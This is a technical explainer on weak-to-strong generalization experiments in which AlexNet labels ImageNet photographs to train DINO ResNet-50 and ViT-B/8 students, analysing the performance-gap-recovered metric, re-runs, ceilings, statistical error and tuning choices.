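# Weak-to-strong generalization on ImageNet: small convnet supervisors and self-supervised vision students

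## What is being tested when a small vision model teaches a larger one?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on answers from a less accurate model and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 and studied it mostly in language models. They also ran a small experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train much stronger vision models. Other groups have since repeated and extended that experiment.

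The motive for the experiment is a problem with supervising future AI systems. Companies steer today's systems largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably check whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so they would be weak supervisors of a system more capable than themselves.

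A direct test would need a system that outperforms people at every task and a way to grade it without relying on human judgement. Burns and colleagues proposed a substitute that anyone can run now. A weak model takes the human's place and labels examples for a strong model, on tasks where the experimenters already know the right answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same setup, in which the strong model represents the much smarter systems that people may one day have to oversee.

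The hope is that the strong model needs very little teaching. Its general pretraining should already have given it features relevant to the task, so the weak labels only have to draw out an existing ability. Researchers call this elicitation. For example, a network that already produces different outputs for whippets and dalmatians may need only a rough indication of which is which, and a classifier that makes many mistakes might be able to provide it.

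### Three models and one score

An experiment of this kind trains three models on the same task. The *weak supervisor* is a modest model trained on true labels. Its predictions on examples outside its training data, right or wrong, are the *weak labels*. The *strong student* is a more capable pretrained model that trains on the weak labels without seeing the true ones. The third model starts from the same pretrained model as the student but trains on true labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

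The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor classifies 50 percent of the test images correctly, the student 65 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50 percent, which many papers write as 0.5.

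A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor. A PGR of 1, or 100 percent, means that the weak labels worked as well as true labels would have. A negative PGR means that the student is worse than the model that labelled its data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an example from a test on photographs. AlexNet had an accuracy of 54.90 percent and the ceiling was 74.49 percent, but the student reached only 49.98 percent with one method of combining three weak supervisors. The paper gives the PGR as about −24 percent (putting its average accuracies into the formula gives −25). Every other method in the comparison had a positive PGR, so the negative value is due more to the method than to the student.

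PGRs on text cover a similarly wide range. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to supervise one with four billion. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data.

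Calculating PGR requires true labels, both for the ceiling and for the final test. In the real problem, people supervising a superhuman system on tasks beyond their own judgement would have no such labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and used true labels for measurement, but recognized that a usable training method would have to work without them.

### The photographs and the networks

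The photographs come from ImageNet, a very large collection organised by noun, following the WordNet dictionary of English. Weak-to-strong experiments use the subset from an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). The organisers withheld the labels for a further 100,000 test images, so papers normally report accuracy on the validation images.

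Each photograph has exactly one correct class out of a thousand, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand tries. Some of the distinctions are hard even for people, since 120 of the classes are dog breeds. The "true" labels are human judgements. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from the internet and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed a given class. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of about 0.3 percent, which is negligible compared with AlexNet's.

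AlexNet is a convolutional network, or convnet, that became well known through the 2012 ImageNet contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and Sutskever was later among the OpenAI researchers who used it as a weak supervisor. A convnet slides small filters across an image, so it processes neighbouring pixels together and responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. PyTorch, a widely used software library, distributes a copy of AlexNet that picks the right class for 56.5 percent of ImageNet pictures and includes it among its five most likely candidates for 79.1 percent.

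Calling AlexNet "small" is slightly misleading. PyTorch's version has 61.1 million parameters, while ResNet-50, one of the networks used as a strong student, has about 23 million, excluding its final classification layer. ResNet-50 is a later and much deeper convnet, with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. A "weak" supervisor in these experiments is therefore a less accurate one, whatever its size, and the formula for PGR uses only accuracy.

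The other student is a vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into square patches, converted each patch into a list of numbers, and fed the sequence to the network as if the patches were words in a sentence. A vision transformer has to learn most of the spatial relations between its patches from data, whereas a convnet's design fixes which pixels are neighbours.

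A vision transformer's name includes a letter for the size of the network and a number for the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/8 is the "Base" model, with 12 layers and roughly 86 million parameters, and uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels. It divides an image 224 pixels square into 28 rows of 28 patches, or 784 in all. Small patches preserve detail but slow the model down. On the same graphics processor, ViT-B/8 processes 63 images a second, compared with 312 for the otherwise identical ViT-B/16.

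Those timings come from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the paper that introduced DINO. DINO is a method of self-supervised pretraining, which means that a network learns features from images without any human class labels. The method keeps two copies of one network. It cuts several crops from a photograph, some large and some small, and alters them, for instance by shifting the colours or adding blur. The first copy processes all the crops and the second only the large ones. Training adjusts the first copy until its output on one crop matches the second copy's output on a different crop of the same photograph. The second copy has no training of its own, because its weights are simply a slow-moving average of the first copy's weights. Matching would be trivially easy if the network gave the same output for every photograph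 in the world, so DINO recentres and sharpens the second copy's outputs to rule that out. (Caron and colleagues call the two copies "student" and "teacher", which has nothing to do with the strong student and weak supervisor here.)

This procedure produces a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. Pictures of similar things tend to get similar features. Caron and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier. They stored the features of the labelled training images, found the 20 stored images whose features were closest to those of each new picture, and took a vote among their labels. With a small vision transformer, the vote was right for 78.3 percent of ImageNet validation pictures. Burns and colleagues chose DINO because its pretraining used no labels, whereas the pretraining data of language models may include human answers to the test questions.

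DINO is an old method by now. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes it as an influential earlier method and names DINOv2 as its direct successor. Weak-to-strong experiments have still tended to use the older networks, which at least makes their results easier to compare. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) keeps AlexNet as the supervisor and the DINO versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 as the students.

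### How the student trains on the labels

A DINO network produces features without class names, so it needs an added classifier to label images. In a *linear probe*, the experimenters freeze the pretrained network and train only one simple classifier on top. For each class, the classifier multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total wins. ViT-B/8 represents an image with 768 features, so a basic probe for 1,000 classes has 768,000 weights, plus one constant per class. *Fine-tuning* also starts with a new final layer, but training changes the pretrained network's weights too, about 85 million of them in this case.

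A linear probe can only reweight the features a network learned in pretraining. For DINO that is often enough. Using true labels, Caron and colleagues reached 80.1 percent on ImageNet with a linear probe on ViT-B/8 and 75.3 percent with one on ResNet-50, while a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start reached 79.3 percent. *DINOv2* (2023) describes fine-tuning as optional for its networks because the frozen features are so good. Language models can benefit more from fine-tuning. On a subset of their text tasks, Burns and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72 percent for linear probes with true labels and 82 percent for fine-tuning.

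The student and the ceiling therefore have to use the same training procedure, or the PGR would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the training method. Even then, the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Caron and colleagues got 80.1 percent with the DINO ViT-B/8. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses the same model as its strong model, but reports a ceiling of only 74.49 percent. Caron and colleagues warned that both probing and fine-tuning are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

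The labels also come in two forms. Suppose AlexNet processes a photograph of a whippet and assigns a probability of 0.45 to "Italian greyhound", 0.40 to "whippet" and 0.15 to all the other classes together. The *hard label* is the most probable class, here "Italian greyhound", which is wrong. The *soft label* is the whole list of probabilities. It also ranks the wrong class first, but it retains the information that "whippet" was a close second. Training on soft labels is the basis of knowledge distillation, a technique designed mainly to compress models by making a small network mimic a large one. In weak-to-strong training, the large network learns from the small one.

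With either form, the standard training objective is the cross-entropy loss. For one image it is

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the label gives to class k, qₖ is the probability that the student gives to it, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. A hard label sets p to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so the loss shrinks as the student grows more certain of that class. With a soft label, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's. In the whippet example, a perfectly obedient student would therefore put "Italian greyhound" first under either kind of label.

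This loss does not distinguish AlexNet's correct labels from its mistakes, and a student that copied both would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that the DINO students were much more accurate than AlexNet. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes an equally odd case, in which a student with 60 percent accuracy trains on the labels of a supervisor with 70 percent accuracy and reaches 75 percent.

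## What did the AlexNet-to-DINO experiment do, and what did it find?

Burns and colleagues' paper, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, is mostly about language models. They described the image experiment in three paragraphs and a small table in an appendix to the December 2023 version. The experiment has only a few steps, and most later work on images starts from it.

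### Labels, features and a probe

Burns and colleagues began with an AlexNet already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran it on the 50,000 validation images and kept its predictions as the weak labels.

AlexNet learned from the true labels of the training photographs, so it would probably label those photographs more accurately than new ones, and a student trained on AlexNet's labels for them would get unrealistically good supervision. The validation photographs are new to AlexNet, so its mistakes on them are the ones it would make in normal use.

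AlexNet's accuracy in this experiment was 56.6 percent, so about 22,600 of every 40,000 weak labels would be correct and 17,400 would be wrong. The errors follow a pattern because they depend on what is in the picture. Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than random ones.

Next, they extracted features from the photographs with two DINO networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. Both networks stayed frozen, so each one always produced the same features for a given photograph and needed to process it only once.

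Training the student then only required fitting a linear probe. Burns and colleagues fitted it on the features and weak labels of 40,000 photographs and kept the other 10,000 for the test. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 photographs.

The ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 passes over the 40,000 photographs, or about 6,260 updates, while the ViT-B/8 probe trained for only five passes, or about 1,565 updates. Burns and colleagues do not explain the difference.

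For the strong ceilings, they trained probes on true labels. The ResNet-50 probe reached 63.7 percent accuracy and the ViT-B/8 probe 74.9 percent, well below the 75.3 and 80.1 percent that Caron and colleagues reported for linear probes on the same networks. This is likely because Caron and colleagues used the whole training set, with nearly 1,300 photographs per class, while the 40,000 validation photographs used here provide only about 40 per class. The ceilings therefore estimate how well a DINO network can do with about 40 correctly labelled photographs per class.

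Oddly, the weak supervisor, AlexNet, learned from 1.28 million human labels, about 32 times as many as the strong ceiling probes had. The ResNet-50 probe was still seven points more accurate than AlexNet, which shows how useful the self-supervised features are.

### Both students beat AlexNet

On the 10,000 test photographs, the ResNet-50 student was right 60.7 percent of the time and the ViT-B/8 student 64.2 percent. The formula for PGR gives:

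ResNet-50: (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58 percent

ViT-B/8: (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42 percent

Burns and colleagues report 57.8 and 41.5 percent, and summarise the result as a PGR on the order of 50 percent.

Of the 10,000 test pictures, the ResNet-50 student classified about 410 more correctly than AlexNet did, and the ViT-B/8 student about 760 more. These are net gains. A student may have corrected more of AlexNet's mistakes than the net gain while misclassifying some pictures that AlexNet got right.

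ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy than ResNet-50, 7.6 points compared with 4.1, but it recovered a smaller share of a much larger gap. It finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, while ResNet-50 finished 3 points below its own. If ViT-B/8 had recovered the same share as ResNet-50, its accuracy would have been about 67 percent.

Which measure matters more depends on the question. Someone who wants the best classifier that AlexNet's labels can produce should choose ViT-B/8. The ViT-B/8 student was about as good as the ResNet-50 ceiling model (64.2 against 63.7 percent), so better features made up for more than 17,000 wrong labels. Someone who wants to know how much of a student's ability weak supervision leaves unused would worry more about ViT-B/8, because its unused share was larger.

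Two students are too few to establish that PGR falls as students get stronger, and these two also differed in architecture and length of training. Such a trend would be bad news for supervising superhuman systems, where the gap between supervisor and student could be very large.

Burns and colleagues concluded that weak-to-strong generalization is not limited to language. They also took the result as evidence that a student can outdo its supervisor on a task it was only indirectly pretrained for, since DINO was pretrained without class labels.

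### The re-runs

OpenAI released the code for the AlexNet-to-DINO experiment in a separate directory of its public repository, *weak to strong*. The original experiment needs only the validation photographs, because both networks come already trained, and it needs little computing power. In the image experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, each run used a single graphics card, and training a student took at most an hour once the researchers had stored the features. Training a new AlexNet supervisor took longer, up to a day.

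That paper contains two re-runs of the plain experiment, in which the student trains on the weak labels without any special method. The re-run with ViT-B/8 averages ten experiments. To get several different supervisors, the researchers took PyTorch's AlexNet, replaced its final layer with a random one and trained it again for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). These supervisors averaged 54.90 percent accuracy, slightly worse than the original AlexNet, but the students reached 66.83 percent, 2.6 points more than the original ViT-B/8 student. With a ceiling of 74.49 percent, the PGR was 61 percent.

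The re-run with ResNet-50 stayed closer to the original. The researchers used PyTorch's AlexNet without retraining it and randomly split the validation images into training and test sets five times. The average PGR was 74 percent. They didn't report the student's accuracy, but it works out to about 62 percent from the other figures.

| Experiment | Student network | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
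|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | ResNet-50 | 56.26 | about 62 (implied) | 64.00 | 74.0 |
| Burns and colleagues | ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | ViT-B/8 | 54.90 | 66.83 | 74.49 | 61.0 |

The main finding held up, with the student clearly more accurate than its supervisor in all four cases. The PGR was higher in both re-runs than in the original. The stronger student again gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the PGR for ViT-B/8 rose by almost 20 points from the original to the re-run.

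*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* reports a third experiment with AlexNet and the same two DINO networks. It averages results over ten runs and plots the accuracy of the ViT-B/8 student, which again beat the original 64.2 percent. This experiment is more a variation on the original than a repetition because it used a different kind of student.

The probe had 100 classifiers, or heads, instead of the original's one. Each head assigned a probability to every class, and the student's answer was a weighted average of the 100 sets of probabilities. On ViT-B/8, this raised the number of trainable parameters from under a million to about 77 million.

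The loss was also different. In place of the standard cross-entropy, the misfit paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and reversed the roles of the supervisor's probabilities (p) and the student's (q):

loss = Σ qₖ log (qₖ / pₖ)

The reversed loss penalizes confident disagreement with AlexNet less than the standard loss does. In the whippet example, AlexNet gave "Italian greyhound" a probability of 0.45 and "whippet" 0.40. As the student's probability for "whippet" approaches 1, its probability for "Italian greyhound" approaches zero, and the standard loss grows without limit. Under the reversed loss, a student that puts all its probability on "whippet" has a loss of log(1/0.40), or about 0.92, compared with about 0.80 for "Italian greyhound". The student can therefore choose the less likely of two close candidates with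 little extra loss. Choosing a class to which AlexNet gave a probability of one in a thousand would produce a loss of about 6.9. The reversed loss still doesn't favor disagreement, because it is lowest, at zero, when the student copies AlexNet's probabilities exactly.

The researchers chose this training method because their theory of why students improve requires it. The experiment cannot show that the method works better than the ordinary one, because they changed the number of heads and the loss together and compared the result with the published 64.2 percent. They left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work. The plain ViT-B/8 student in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also beat 64.2 percent, which suggests that neither change is necessary to do so.

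They also ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On both datasets, the student that disagreed more with AlexNet's labels was more accurate.

### Why the numbers differ

The supervisor's lower accuracy can explain only part of the higher PGR for ViT-B/8. It widens the gap, so the student has more to gain. If the student's accuracy had stayed at the original 64.2 percent while the supervisor and the ceiling changed to their new values, the PGR would have risen from 41.5 to about 47 percent. The rest of the rise, to 61 percent, came from the student's higher accuracy, even though its training labels contained more mistakes.

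The students also seem to depend little on which AlexNet labelled the photographs. Across the ten experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.80 points for the supervisors and 0.10 for the students. This makes it less likely that the researchers happened to train an unusually helpful set of supervisors. Retraining the final layer may still have changed something that accuracy does not measure, such as how AlexNet spreads its probability over the classes it confuses.

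Chance in how the photographs were divided could also explain some of the difference between the original and new results, but probably not all of it. For the ResNet-50 student, the PGR had a standard deviation of 5.67 points over the five random divisions. The original result of 57.8 percent is 16 points below the new average, or nearly three standard deviations.

The most plausible explanation is that the two teams trained the probe differently. Burns and colleagues report a single learning rate and a fixed number of epochs for each network. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports a search on image tasks over learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and between 30 and 100 epochs, with the learning rate lowered on a cosine schedule. Its ceiling for ViT-B/8 was still close to the original, at 74.49 percent compared with 74.9. If tuning is the explanation, it changed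 accuracy only slightly with true labels but by more than two points with weak ones.

That pattern would make sense, because a probe trained on weak labels can learn the general pattern and then go on to fit the supervisor's mistakes, so the settings that control how closely it fits the labels matter more. With true labels, the only harmful things to learn are accidents of a small training set. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they trained language models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked gave a higher PGR.

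For their linear probes on text, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by how well the student agreed with the weak labels, without using true labels. The re-runs used settings chosen by "validation loss", which could refer to weak or true labels. If it was true labels, some of the student's advantage came from information that a human supervisor of a superhuman system would lack.

The form of the weak labels may also have varied. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their text classification tasks, but their appendix on images does not specify which kind they used. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes soft labels for its method, and its plain student probably trained on them too. The reversed loss in the misfit paper requires soft labels, because a hard label would give 999 classes zero probability, making the loss infinite. Liu and Alahi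 (2024) switched soft labels off in the scripts for *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition*.

Liu and Alahi's version of the experiment also differs substantially from the original, although they built their code on OpenAI's image directory. They retrained AlexNet and replaced the student with ViT-S/14, a smaller vision transformer from the DINOv2 family. They trained the student for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the original. Because the supervisor, student and ceiling all differ, a PGR from this version cannot be used to confirm or contradict the original 41.5 percent.

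Burns and colleagues do not state in the appendix how many runs are behind each number or whether the learning rate changed during training. Later researchers who built on their code adopted a cosine schedule, which suggests that the original experiment may have used one too. Because the two teams started from the same program, they may also have made the same hidden choices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experiments written from scratch.

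The published 64.2 percent is a poor baseline for testing a new training method, because a method could beat it through better tuning alone. The two plain ViT-B/8 students differ by 2.6 points, while the auxiliary confidence loss, a method meant to improve on plain training, added only 1.4 points when the same researchers ran both methods. A fair comparison requires retraining the plain student with the same supervisor and photographs, and tuning it as carefully as the new method.

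## How far can the recovered-gap figures be trusted?

PGR is a ratio of two differences, so a small change in any of the three accuracies can change it a lot. ResNet-50 is the clearest example, because only 7.1 points separated AlexNet from the ceiling in the original experiment. One extra point of student accuracy would have raised its PGR by 14 points, while a ceiling one point higher, with student accuracy unchanged, would have lowered it by 7. ViT-B/8 had a gap of 18.3 points, so the same changes would have raised its PGR by about 5.5 points and lowered it by about 2.

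### The choice of ceiling

The original ceilings come from probes trained on only 40,000 labelled photographs. Suppose the supervisor and the students stay exactly as they were, but the ceilings are the accuracies that Caron and colleagues reached with the full training set, 80.1 percent for ViT-B/8 and 75.3 percent for ResNet-50:

ViT-B/8: (64.2 − 56.6) / (80.1 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 23.5 ≈ 32 percent

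ResNet-50: (60.7 − 56.6) / (75.3 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 18.7 ≈ 22 percent

The same substitution works for the re-runs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*.

| Experiment | PGR with the experiment's own ceiling (%) | PGR with the full-training-set ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ResNet-50 | 57.8 | 22 |
| Original, ViT-B/8 | 41.5 | 32 |
| Re-run, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 30 |
| Re-run, ViT-B/8 | 61.0 | 47 |

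With the higher ceilings, every figure falls and the order of the two students reverses. ResNet-50 recovers the larger share of its gap under the experiments' own ceilings, but ViT-B/8 does under the higher ones. The conclusion that stronger students recover less therefore depends on how many labelled photographs the ceiling probe was trained on.

ResNet-50's recovered-gap figure drops further because its ceiling rises by 11.6 points, compared with 5.2 for ViT-B/8. One likely reason for the larger rise is ResNet-50's larger probe. ResNet-50 represents a photograph with 2,048 features and ViT-B/8 with 768, so the ResNet-50 probe has more than two million weights, and 40 photographs per class may be too few to fit them.

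The 40,000-photograph ceiling is the one that fits the definition of PGR. It uses the same probe and the same photographs as the student, and only the labels differ, so the gap between student and ceiling is due to AlexNet's mistakes. For the full-training-set ceiling, Caron and colleagues used about 32 times as many photographs and randomly cropped and flipped them during training. The gap between a student and that ceiling therefore reflects the student's smaller set of photographs as well as its bad labels.

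Still, the higher ceiling better fits Burns and colleagues' intuitive description of the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows". A ViT-B/8 probe with 74.9 percent accuracy clearly falls short of that when the same network can support 80.1 percent. The 32 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of how much of DINO's ability the whole arrangement has drawn out. But it measures a different quantity from the 41.5 percent in the original paper, so the two don't belong in the same column.

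A full-scale experiment would give the student more photographs as well. AlexNet could train on half of the ImageNet training set and label the other half, as Burns and colleagues did with their text datasets. The student and the ceiling model would then each learn from about 640 photographs per class instead of 40. The student would probably improve too, so its PGR could be well above 32 percent.

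### Chance in the test photographs

The original test used 10,000 photographs. A different 10,000 would have given slightly different accuracies, and the usual formula for the size of this effect is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test photographs. For the ResNet-50 student, p is 0.607 and n is 10,000, so the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. That sounds small, but PGR divides it by the gap. Over a gap of 7.1 points it becomes about 7 points of PGR, and over the 18.3-point gap of ViT-B/8 it becomes 2.6.

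With the common margin of two standard errors on either side, the ResNet-50 result is compatible with about 44 to 71 percent, and the ViT-B/8 result with about 36 to 47 percent. These ranges are too wide for the decimal in "57.8 percent" to be meaningful.

This calculation ignores chance variation in the accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling model. Including it would raise the ResNet-50 figure from 7 points to more than 8 if all three accuracies varied independently. The calculation also ignores that all three models were tested on the same photographs. An easy set of photographs helps all of them, and if all three accuracies rise by the same amount, PGR stays the same. Accounting for this would lower the figure.

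The ResNet-50 re-run provides a check on the simple formula. Its gap was slightly wider, and the formula predicts a standard deviation of 6.3 points of PGR if the test sets again held 10,000 photographs. The measured value over five random divisions was 5.67. Five divisions are too few to measure a spread precisely, but the formula seems to be about right. AlexNet's accuracy also varied between the divisions, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, even though the researchers used the same network each time and changed only the test photographs.

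The share of the gap recovered is uncertain, but the ResNet-50 student did outperform its AlexNet supervisor. Its 4.1-point lead is about six standard errors, even if the two accuracies are treated as independent.

Error bars can also mislead, because they may leave out the variation that comes from the choice of test photographs. In the re-run, the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points over ten experiments. New test photographs alone should produce a spread of almost 0.5 points, so the ten experiments very probably shared one test set and varied the supervisor. The 0.10 figure is suitable for comparing two training methods on those same photographs, but it greatly understates how much the accuracy might change on others.

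More test photographs would reduce the standard error of the ResNet-50 PGR, but getting it down to 2 points would take about 118,000 of them, more than twice the size of the ImageNet validation set. An option that needs no new photographs is to split the validation set into fifths and test on each in turn, training the probes on the other four. All 50,000 photographs are then used for testing, and the standard error falls to roughly 3 points.

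PGR is almost useless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is very small. In one of the text experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a language model scored 3.45 points below its supervisors, and the ceiling was only 1.59 points above them, so the PGR was −218 percent. A single value like this can badly skew a mean. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released for text tasks reports the median PGR instead, and leaves out pairs of models in which the supervisor is at least as accurate as the ceiling.

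### The strength of the supervisor

PGR also depends on how weak the supervisor is. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained AlexNet's final classification layer for different numbers of iterations, producing supervisors that ranged from poor to fairly good. Each one labeled photographs for a DINO vision transformer with a ceiling of 74 percent, and PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

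This result is stronger than it may seem, because a weaker supervisor raises PGR if the student's accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor at 54 percent, a student at 64 and a ceiling at 74 give a PGR of 50 percent. If the supervisor were at 44 percent and the student still at 64, the student would have recovered 20 of 30 points, for a PGR of 67 percent. PGR would fall below 50 percent only if the student dropped below 59. So on Liu and Alahi's curve, the student must have lost a good deal of accuracy as its supervisor got weaker.

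The ten supervisors in the ViT-B/8 re-run suggest the opposite, that weaker supervisors have slightly higher PGRs, at least over the narrow range they cover. Their students' accuracies varied only an eighth as much as their own, so on average a student lost at most about an eighth of a point for each point its supervisor lost. At a PGR of 61 percent, the student would have to lose more than 0.39 points per supervisor point for PGR to fall.

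The two results probably differ because the supervisors were weak in different ways. The ten AlexNets had the same amount of training but different random starting points, so they had learned much the same things and made somewhat different mistakes. Liu and Alahi's worst supervisors had stopped training early and had presumably not learned some distinctions at all. If that is right, a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how well its student will do.

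Liu and Alahi took their curve as a warning about superhuman systems, whose supervisors could be far weaker than they are. I would give it little weight as evidence for that, since it covers only one weak architecture and one strong one, and a half-trained AlexNet is not much like a person judging work beyond their ability. But the curve does rule out comparing PGRs across papers that use different supervisors. In their main experiments, Liu and Alahi deliberately created a large gap by training the supervisor's final layer for a single epoch. Their plain student therefore started from a harder position than the student in the original paper, so a lower PGR would not mean that they had trained it badly.

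It can also be unclear which student was used. Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* lists ViT-B/14, a DINOv2 network, as the student in its main experiments, but an example script in the paper's code loads the smaller ViT-S/14. The two networks would have different ceilings, so a reader who runs the script may not be repeating the published experiment.

### Settings chosen with true labels

Experimenters must choose how long the student trains, how large its updates are and when to stop. If they have true labels, the obvious approach is to try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy. This is a form of cheating, because the student is supposed to learn without true labels. The ceiling model can legitimately be tuned this way, since it is meant to represent training with true labels, and an undertuned ceiling would inflate PGR by making the gap look smaller.

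It is very tempting to use the true labels to stop training when the student's accuracy peaks, before it learns the supervisor's errors. With a gap as small as ResNet-50's, each point of accuracy gained this way adds 14 points of PGR.

Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the text datasets out of that process, and they tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. They give no rule for choosing the settings in the image experiment, and readers cannot work out how they were chosen from the released code because, according to its notes, it does not use exactly the same settings as the paper.

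There is no sign that this made the original image results too high. If anything, the higher accuracy in the ViT-B/8 re-run suggests that the original student was undertuned.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used "validation loss" to choose the settings for every method, but does not make clear whether that loss was measured against true labels or weak ones. The difference matters because selecting on true labels favours the most accurate student, while selecting on weak labels favours the student that best imitates AlexNet, and that student may be a worse classifier.

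The search was also larger for the paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The listed ranges contain four learning rates and four training lengths, or 16 combinations for a plain student. The paper's method has two further settings, which bring its total to 192. If true labels guided the choice, the larger search gave that method more chances to find a combination that made it look better than it is.

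A person supervising a superhuman system would have no true labels for the hard tasks, so they could not tell when the student's accuracy peaked during training. They could decide when to stop by measuring the student's agreement with the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues did on text, or they could tune the settings on tasks that people can grade and reuse them on harder ones. An image experiment could imitate the second approach by choosing all its settings on 500 of the ImageNet classes and measuring PGR on the other 500.

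Another option is a student with almost nothing to tune, such as the classifier Caron and colleagues used, which labels a photograph by a vote among the 20 nearest stored ones. The stored photographs would carry AlexNet's labels instead of the true ones. This student might be less accurate than a well-tuned probe, but its PGR would depend much less on the experimenter's choices.

### Reporting a comparable PGR

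Two PGRs are worth comparing only if a reader can see what went into them. A paper should give:

- the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling, since PGR alone hides the size of the gap
- the exact pretrained network, and the number of labelled photographs behind both the student and the ceiling
- the number of test photographs, and whether the error bars include a change of test photographs or only new random seeds
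- how the supervisor was trained, and whether its labels were hard or soft
- the settings tried for each method, and whether true or weak labels decided between them
- how the paper averages PGR over several runs or pairs of models, including any pairs it leaves out

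## Why does the student beat the labels it was trained on?

The student in the original experiment trains on about 40 photographs per class. AlexNet labels 56.6 percent of them correctly, so an average class has about 23 right labels and 17 wrong ones. The student can beat AlexNet only if the right labels influence it more than the wrong ones do.

### When mistakes cancel

A linear probe cannot treat every photograph separately, because it gives similar answers to photographs with similar features. In the extreme case where all 40 whippet photographs have exactly the same DINO features, the probe has to give all 40 the same probabilities. With hard labels, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when those probabilities match the shares of the labels. If AlexNet labels 23 of the photographs "whippet" and the other 17 as 17 different classes, the best probabilities are 57.5 percent for "whippet"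 and 2.5 percent for each of the 17 other classes. The probe then classifies all 40 photographs correctly, although AlexNet got only 23 right.

The student can learn a class even when most of its labels are wrong, as long as the right label is the most common one. AlexNet is surely better at some classes than at others, though Burns and colleagues published no breakdown by class. Suppose it recognises only 11 of the 40 whippets. If the 29 errors fall on 29 different classes, "whippet" is still by far the most common label, and the student gets all 40 right. But if all 29 errors are "Italian greyhound", the student calls every whippet an Italian greyhound and gets none right, which is worse than AlexNet's 11.

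Real features differ from one photograph to the next, so the student can also learn errors that its own features predict. Suppose AlexNet labels 23 whippets correctly and calls the other 17 Italian greyhounds, and those 17 are the ones photographed indoors. "Whippet" is still the majority label, but DINO's features probably distinguish a sofa from a lawn, so the probe can fit AlexNet's labels more closely by classifying indoor whippets as Italian greyhounds.

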